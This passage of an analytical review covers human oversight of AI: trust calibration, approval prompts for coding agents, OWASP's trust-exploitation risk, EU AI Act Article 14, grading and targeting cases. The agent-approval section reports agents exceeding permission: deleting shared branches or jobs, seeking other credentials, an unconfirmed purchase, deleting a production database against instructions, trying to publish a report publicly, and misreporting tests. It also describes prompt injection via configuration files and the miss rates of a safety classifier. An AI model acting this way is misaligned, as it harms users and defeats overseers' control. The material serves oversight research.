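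The specific cases people saw mattered more. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated. The type of introduction explained only another 3%. Ventura and colleagues think people noticed how well the AI performed on their set. But part of the 31% may come from how the researchers measured calibration. Someone who rated every case 70 out of 100, without noticing how the AI performed, would look well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on one where it was right half the time. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in how much people trusted the AI.

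A notice may work better if it leads people to check, which Ventura's participants had no way to do. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Kupfer and colleagues on hiring decisions, in which people who learned about possible AI errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. More thorough checking was associated with more accurate decisions.

### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

All these remedies assume that people should match their trust to the system's accuracy. Benk and Sokol argue that this goal fits only what decision theorists call small worlds, where the options and possible outcomes are known. In a large world, some of the options, outcomes or even goals are unknown, and there may be no correct answer to measure trust against.

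The AI can also change what its user wants. If a chatbot persuades someone to value a short route over a safe one, a recommendation that would have been bad beforehand may look good afterwards. Benk and Sokol conclude that no stable standard of trustworthiness remains in such cases.

Benk and Sokol add that trusting an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker in their example, who takes the shorter path on the AI's advice and gets hurt, could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. A study that records only whether the hiker accepted the recommendation would miss these choices. They would rather have AI help people work out their goals and compare strategies than only recommend an option.

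The best reply comes from decision theory. Guo and colleagues (2024), whose work Benk and Sokol discuss, compare a person's results with those of an ideal decision maker who has the same information and knows what each outcome is worth. This comparison defines "appropriate reliance" precisely, which agreement rates do not. In the invented example, the ideal user of the original model would ignore it and get 80% right, so the person who finished at 77% lost three percentage points by relying on it too much. With the model that separated right answers from wrong ones, the ideal user would get 89% right, and someone who ignored the model would lose nine percentage points.

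Benk and Sokol answer that the method works only after someone has settled what the decision is about. They are right that it cannot choose the hiker's goals. But decisions in a large world also depend on factual claims, such as how long each path is and whether the storm will arrive within an hour. A hiker who is wrong about these may choose badly even with clear goals, and researchers can check storm forecasts over many storms without deciding which hike was best. It therefore makes more sense for an AI to attach 95% confidence to the claim "the left path is shorter" than to the advice "take the left path."

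## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can use software tools to take actions that a chatbot can only recommend, such as deleting a file. Many agents therefore show permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The person often has less information than the doctors in the diagnosis trials, who had the full written case as well as the model's answer. They may see only the proposed command and the agent's own description of it.

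### From proposal to execution

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, includes an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on a developer's own computer and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

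Suppose an agent that asks for permission receives the same request. The details here are invented:

1. The developer types "clean up old branches".
2. The agent lists the branches on the server. This changes nothing, so it does not ask for permission.
3. The agent selects the 14 branches whose names start with "test" and that nobody has changed for 90 days.
4. It proposes a command to delete them, with the description "Remove stale test branches".
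5. The developer can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and turn off similar prompts in future.
6. If the developer approves, the server deletes the branches and the agent reports that the clean-up is complete.

To make a sound decision at step 5, the developer would have to answer several questions.

| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Will this delete local branches or shared ones? | In the command, for someone who can read it |
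| Which 14 branches will it delete? | In the output of step 2 |
| Does any of them hold work that exists nowhere else? | In the project's history |
| Is a colleague still using one? | With the colleague |
| Can anyone restore them afterwards? | In the server's settings and other people's copies |

The prompt shows only whether the branches are local or shared. The agent inferred from names and dates that they are "stale", and the developer cannot check this without looking at the branches. If that takes three minutes, it is worthwhile for one risky command. But doing it for 50 prompts would take two and a half hours, which may be about as much time as the developer meant to save by using the agent.

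### Human-agent trust exploitation

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community led by a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. In December 2025 it released a list of the ten most critical security risks for AI agents, developed with more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The ninth risk, ASI09, is "human-agent trust exploitation".

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), OWASP's announcement of the list, describes the risk as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines it as abusing users' trust and "authority bias" to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, helped review the list. The security company Aikido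 notes that an attacker or a misaligned agent (one pursuing goals its users do not share) could exploit this trust.

According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, ASI09 is the only one of OWASP's ten risks that targets the user's reasoning about what to approve rather than the agent's code or data. People may trust an agent with a human-like manner as they would a colleague. They may scrutinize an agent less if it presents itself as an authority, and a plausible explanation can make a harmful action look routine.

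Of these three influences, explanations have the best support. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, advisers who could argue for an answer won far more first disagreements than one-line hints did. Authority has some support too. Airline pilots shut down a healthy engine because an alert system reported a fire. The case for a human-like manner is weaker, because the warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was no more persuasive than the neutral one. None of these experiments involved approving an agent's actions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten risks, but not for this one.

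PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* lists the defences as explicit human confirmation, logs that nobody can alter, records of where content came from, checks on whether an agent departs from its plan, and visual cues that make high-impact actions stand out. Explicit confirmation is a weak defence by itself, because a polished explanation that persuades someone to approve an action may well persuade them to confirm it too.

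### Error, manipulation and misreporting

A person can approve a harmful action because the agent has made an honest mistake, an outsider has manipulated it, or it misreports its work. The approval request may look the same in each case, but the person would need different evidence to detect each problem.

In an honest error, the agent is working on the user's task but misunderstands the request, the target or the limits of its authority. In an example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent ran into a login error and started searching for other credentials without asking. An agent will usually repeat its mistake when it describes such an action, so even a clear description is not enough. The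 user also needs to see who owns the job or what the credential is for.

Manipulation often takes the form of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or other material that the agent reads. SC Media describes demonstrations in which coding assistants followed instructions hidden in a shared configuration file. The assistants added an outside script to the files they generated but did not mention it in their replies, so a user who read only the replies could not have known there was anything to refuse.

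An outsider may also take over an agent or tool that a company already trusts. If the company lets it act without approval, the attacker does not have to trick an employee into approving an action. Limiting what the agent or tool can do would then protect the company better than training employees to read approval prompts carefully.

An agent misreports when its account of its work does not match what it did. For example, an agent might report that a program passed all its tests when the agent ran only half of them. Whether or not the false report is deliberate, it will mislead a manager who does not check the test records.

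Some agents act without the user's approval or against instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation, and a production database that Replit's AI assistant deleted despite instructions forbidding it. Permission settings can block such actions even when an agent ignores its instructions.

### How people use permission prompts

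Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier engineering post reported 93%. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval.

One explanation is that people care more about what an agent will do than about how it will do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that users make about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each instruction sets off about ten actions on average. Permission prompts concern the part of the work that users have mostly handed over. But the two rejection rates do not show that people are better at spotting danger in plans, since people may reject a plan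 just because they prefer another approach.

Many users also turn prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program to run, for example, can let an agent do almost anything, because the agent can write a Python program to do it. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

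Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

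Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical reading, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new users and still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Not all interruptions are safety monitoring, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

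The trend may also reflect who kept using the agent rather than a change in individuals' habits, since people who distrusted it may have stopped long before their 750th session. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that some of the shift may reflect the product's settings, since new users had to approve each action unless they changed the default.

### What an approval rate cannot show

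Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention after approving many requests. A 97% approval rate could result from this fatigue or from careful review of an agent that rarely proposes anything dangerous.

The approval rate for an agent's requests, like the agreement rate between a person and an AI adviser, is uninformative unless somebody knows which requests were bad. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful developer refuses those ten and another 20 that are unnecessary. A careless developer refuses 30 at random and, on average, stops fewer than one of the dangerous ten. Both approve 97%. If none of the requests were dangerous, approving all 1,000 without reading them would do no harm.

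Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve an AI agent's actions. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the approval prompt for an ordinary command showed a clearly dangerous one instead, although approving it did not run anything harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

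Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, though people who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier from the start. Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have read the commands or may not have understood them.

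Having a tester review the commands that auto mode's classifier let through would have helped very little. The testers refused six of those 116 commands, which would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, so adding them would have helped less than their overall refusal rate suggests.

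The experiment probably underestimates how carefully people protect their own work, because the testers were in an environment built for the study and none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since agents that stop less often appeal more to customers. Still, developers would have to be several times more vigilant on their own projects to match the classifier.

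Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each mode.

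### When the finished work is wrong

An agent can produce a worthless result even when every step it takes is harmless. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed this problem among 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Each had 30 minutes to complete a data-science task that a large US software company had used in hiring. They thought aloud as they worked with GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

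The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left. Participants were told this and had to invent a substitute for the missing record, but the agent's usual approach was circular, an error known as label leakage. For instance, it might assume that employees who work long hours and attend few meetings have left, then train a model to predict departures from hours and meetings. In the researchers' own trials, such models scored above 90% accuracy because they had only relearned the agent's made-up rule.

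Participants submitted 20 notebooks, of which 15 presented a trained model, and 11 of those 15 contained this error. A permission prompt would not have helped, because running the code did no damage. To find the error, someone had to ask where the departures in the data came from.

People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Those with more data-science expertise more often broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and reviewed the agent's work critically. They understood the result better but completed less of the task. The original applicants had several days to do the task without AI, so the time limit may have forced participants to choose between finishing and understanding. With a longer deadline, people might be able to do both.

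Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident, engaged and satisfied, and found the work less mentally demanding, but the quality of their work was no better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. With 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality, and Ma and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

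The much larger analysis of Claude Code sessions also found an advantage for people who know the subject. Novices achieved success that Anthropic could verify, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users. But a model rated each user's expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success. It partly relied on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made the user look more expert.

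Experts also set off more actions with each instruction, about 12 compared with five for novices. Experts may give precise instructions, let the agent carry them out and then examine the result, which would reconcile this difference with Ma and colleagues' finding that experts stayed more involved.

A run of good results can still mislead an expert. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in agents' accuracy have brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Someone who turns off the approval prompts after ten successes may therefore be trusting an agent that fails 10% of the time.

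### Safeguards that need less attention

Designers can make approvals easier to judge, or make them matter less. The main options protect against different problems.

| Safeguard | Honest error | Manipulated agent | Misreported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts, ranked by risk | Leaves time to check the target | Can flag an unexpected destination | Little help |
| Reversible actions | Allows recovery | Cannot undo a leak | Helps once someone notices |
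| Narrow permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Little help |
| Independent evidence | Shows the real target | Shows the real destination | Exposes the difference |

Ranking approval prompts by risk could save reviewers a lot of time. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that businesses and developers had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At three minutes each, reviewing 1,000 actions would take 50 hours, while reviewing only the eight irreversible ones would take 24 minutes. However, Anthropic used a model to classify the actions, and some reversible actions can do serious harm before anyone reverses them.

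The ranking can also be wrong. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

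Only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions set off false alarms, which would bring back the fatigue if they were frequent. Anthropic describes auto mode as a big improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

A wrong approval does less harm when the action can be undone. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because version control software keeps earlier copies and developers can review the changes. Other agents could save an email as a draft or move a file to the bin. Disclosing a secret, however, cannot be undone. In one incident at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt,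 but if the report had gone online, deleting it would not have erased the copies others had made.

Narrow permissions work even if nobody is paying attention. If the agent in the branch example could delete only local branches, its misunderstanding could not affect the team. The same limit would hold against a hijacked agent, however convincing its explanation. But permissions are hard to keep narrow. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of a computer or network, as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. In another incident Anthropic describes, a user asked for read-only access to billing information and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The broad Python rules that users write also widen permissions, removing most of the limits that the prompts were meant to enforce.

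Independent evidence is the only one of the four that directly addresses misreporting. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording each tool an agent uses, the details of the request, the system it affects and whether a human approved it. Reviewers can then compare the agent's stated plan with its actions. The guidance warns that an agent's written reasoning is also model output and may not reflect the computation behind its decision. The software that runs the agent should write the log, because a log written by the agent would be another self-report.

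Auto mode applies this principle to its classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. A person answering an approval prompt usually gets a fluent description and little of the evidence. In the branch example, a better prompt would omit the word "stale" and list the 14 branches, with each one's last author, date of last change and any work that exists nowhere else. The version control system can supply all of this without the agent's summary.

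Logs and lists take time to read, so they are most practical for the few actions that risk ranking identifies. They also don't show users what to look for. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study could see the agent's code, but most of those who built a model submitted one with a circular error.

Anthropic argues against legal rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such rules would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company would benefit commercially without these rules, but its experiment with testers supports the argument for ordinary prompts. The experiment did not test whether people do better when prompts are rare and show exactly what an action will change.

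## Human review as a safeguard: the EU AI Act and military targeting

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk while those systems are in use. One way to do this is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must check or approve an output before it takes effect. The article makes this review compulsory for only one kind of system.

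High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, marking students' work and recognising faces at a distance. Annex I covers AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers, who supply the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the safeguards in, or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out.

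The fourth paragraph lists what the people doing the overseeing must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly |
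| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar |

Clause (b) calls this tendency "automation bias". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that providers must enable awareness of it, but awareness may not change what people do. Skitka's students still followed 43% of wrong prompts after being warned about this mistake. Clause (a) is demanding too, since only six of the 48 people in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-recording experiment mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable.

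The fifth paragraph makes human review compulsory when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second check helps only if it is independent, as with dual approval of payments. Where EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can waive the rule by law for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

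Most of these duties fall on the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty on the individual reviewer or sets a maximum caseload, a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A deployer could therefore comply with the wording by assigning a trained and authorised reviewer who misses most errors.

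The EU AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes already applies, but its duty to make high-risk systems overseeable does not, so any evidence about how well human oversight works has to come from elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same dates for the oversight article. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates. The Annex III rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, and the Annex I rules on 2 August 2027.

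### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan questioned such rules before the Act became law. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume that people can, they legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

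Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that decides claims and gets one in 50 wrong. When critics object, the agency says a case officer will review every decision, but then gives the officer a few minutes per case. If a claimant who lost their income complains, the agency and the vendor can both point to the officer's signature. The officer takes the blame for an error that the vendor's system made and the agency's schedule made hard to catch. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers often "have many cases to review" and little time.

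Experiments can test for the first flaw Green identifies. The second, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, is harder to prove. One would need to know whether agencies would have dropped those systems if they could not have promised a human reviewer, and a survey of policies cannot show that, but his point about blame does not depend on it. Making reviewers bear the blame does not seem to improve their checking, since doctors in Liu and Wu's experiment did no better when told that they bore full responsibility.

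There are still good reasons to keep a human reviewer. The reviewer may know something that isn't in the system's data, such as that a student was ill for most of the term. If the reviewer can reverse decisions, people harmed by them can also appeal. And repealing an oversight rule would leave a faulty system in use, possibly with no one reviewing its decisions.

Green would make institutions the main safeguard rather than fully automate decisions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. Article 14 partly meets his objection because it requires oversight in addition to the Act's other requirements, not as a substitute for them. But it does not include a test of whether a particular group of reviewers catches errors.

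### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), published in PNAS Nexus in June, tested whether experts correct a machine's mistakes. The participants were 1,339 working teachers in Greece, and their task was one that Annex III covers when AI does it.

Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with five answers, a mark of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which answers were right. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercises, which had four right answers and a fair mark of 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one right answer and a fair mark of 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one, which was three points if a teacher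 left the 5 unchanged.

| The mark of 5 was | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger if teachers believed an AI had given it, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval includes an effect larger than the one for harsh marks.

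Whether teachers thought a mark came from an AI or a colleague explains only a small part of the error they left uncorrected. If few of them overshot the fair mark, they removed about 54% of the harsh error when they thought a colleague had made it and 47% when they thought an AI had. For lenient errors, the figures were about 36% and 40%. About half or more of an obvious error therefore remained after review in every case. Some of that may reflect honest disagreement about what the work deserved. Every group saw the suggested mark of 5 before marking the exercise, so the experiment could not measure how far it moved teachers' own marks towards 5.

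The errors in this experiment were hard to miss, despite the word "miss" in the paper's title, because a teacher only had to count the correct answers. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people will overrule a mark than of whether they can find a mistake. It is more relevant to clause (d) of Article 14, the power to override, than to clause (a). Real marking errors are less obvious, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could either make teachers rely more on the AI or prompt them to judge more independently.

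Goulas and colleagues think teachers took strictness as a sign that the AI was competent. In their analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect on harsh marks, and its perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two overlap. This explanation is shaky because teachers rated the grader after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated human graders as more able than AI for harsh and lenient marks alike, which is hard to reconcile with the AI seeming more competent.

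The teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand more than a colleague's, even though they were generally sceptical of AI grading. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, and several stressed in their comments that a machine might not know about things such as a student's learning difficulties or troubled family.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological literacy highly. It was not significant among older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees or those who rated their literacy lower. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou calling this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups don't really differ, and the paper advises caution because some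 confidence intervals overlap.

### When a person improves on the machine

A reviewer might correct some errors and introduce others, so the test of human review is whether the person and the machine together perform better than either one alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

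People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended largely on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, show the difference.

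| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. This is a problem for human review as a safeguard, because an organisation has most reason to adopt AI where it outperforms the staff who will review it.

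Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI and to keep the analysis up to date. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results could support the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

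Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Having a reviewer repeat the AI's whole decision may therefore be a poor use of a person, although the experiments being compared also differed in other ways.

Reviewers can also give AI predictions too little weight, as radiologists did in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). Their performance did not improve on average when they had the predictions, but it did when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. This supports the argument that a reviewer is most valuable for what they know independently of the machine.

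Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers in only ten. When people received explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. This pattern fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people could not identify a bad adviser without feedback. Many official reviewers are in the same position, since they may never hear what became of the decisions they approved.

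These averages all weight errors equally. Article 14 is meant to prevent harm, so a reviewer who slightly lowered average accuracy could still be worth having if they stopped the worst mistakes. The meta-analyses do not show whether reviewers do that.

### A reviewer with 500 decisions

Suppose the invented benefits agency's system decides 500 claims and gets 2% of them wrong. The officer who reviews the decisions catches 30% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions.

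| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer flags | 3 | 24.5 | 27.5 |
| Officer approves | 7 | 465.5 | 472.5 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The officer misses seven errors and raises about 27 flags, of which three (11%) are correct. After the review, 1.5% of the approved decisions are wrong, compared with 2% of all decisions before it.

Whether the review helps depends on what the agency does with the flagged decisions. If a specialist examines each one and always decides correctly, the errors fall from ten to seven, but this requires about 27 extra examinations. If the agency reverses every flagged decision, it corrects three errors and creates 24 or 25 new ones. The final error rate is then 6.3%, more than three times the rate without review.

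The same officer would be useful with a worse system. If p is the system's error rate and the agency reverses every flagged decision, the review corrects 0.30 × p of all decisions and wrongly reverses 0.05 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%. Above that rate, the officer corrects more errors than they introduce. This is one way to explain why people tended to help weak systems and hinder strong ones in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis.

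### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In signal detection terms, the officer has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.12, between those of the players in the 2021 and 2026 listening games. The officer catches so few errors largely because they need strong evidence before they object. The next table shows what would happen if the officer's sensitivity stayed the same and only their willingness to object changed.

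| Officer's willingness to object | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct decisions flagged, of 490 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.1 | 141 | 5% |
| As in the example | 3.0 | 24.5 | 11% |
| Low | 1.1 | 4.9 | 19% |

To catch seven of the ten errors, the officer would have to question 141 correct decisions, which few managers would tolerate. As the officer hears about more mistaken flags, they are likely to want more evidence before raising the next one, which moves them towards the bottom row. Their flags then look more accurate, but nearly nine in ten errors go through.

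Experiments on visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Rare errors also give a reviewer few examples to learn from, and the same is true for users of a chatbot that is usually right.

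Making a system more accurate can therefore make its reviewer less effective. If the system improved until only one decision in 500 was wrong, the officer would probably catch less than 30% of those errors. The agency would still be better off because there would be fewer errors in total, but it would be wrong to assume that the officer still provided as much protection as before.

### Measuring a reviewer

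The agency's records would show that the officer reviewed all 500 claims and approved 94.5% of them. An officer who flagged 27 or 28 claims at random without reading any would leave the same record and catch about half an error on average. Sign-off records have the same weakness as approval rates for permission prompts.

Checking a sample of approved decisions is of limited help. If an auditor carefully re-examined 50 of the 472 decisions the officer approved, the sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the seven errors. To find out how many errors the officer misses, the auditor would have to redo most of the work.

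Planted errors avoid this problem because the agency already knows where they are. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the agency planted 50 wrong decisions and the officer caught 15, the officer's estimated catch rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. That estimate is imprecise but enough to show that the officer misses most errors. Anthropic used the same method when it showed testers a dangerous command and found that 13.6% refused it.

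A fair test has to keep errors rare. Adding all 50 planted errors to one batch of 500 would raise the error rate from 2% to about 11%, and the officer would probably become more alert. Adding ten per batch would take five batches and still double the rate to about 4%. The planted errors must also resemble the system's own. An officer may easily spot an altered date of birth but miss a well-argued decision that rests on the wrong rule. The agency also needs to count mistaken flags, because otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by flagging every decision.

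Article 14 does not mention planted errors, but a deployer could use the results of such tests to show that its reviewers had the "competence" and "support" that Article 26 demands. The results would also be the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to provide in advance.

### Minab and the Maven targeting system

The AI Act would not apply to the most serious recent case. Its second article excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), and the European Commission confirms that the exclusion applies regardless of the type of organisation involved. But defenders of military AI often give the same assurance, that a person makes the final decision.

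On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). US forces were using Maven, partly AI-based targeting software from the American company Palantir. The article reports that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on out-of-date intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

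The most detailed account comes from an investigation that Bloomberg published in September, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays its findings that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds, and that the causes included flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline overstates these findings, since the officials named several causes and the Pentagon itself has published no conclusion. The Russian-language report *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) retells the Bloomberg investigation, so it is not independent corroboration.

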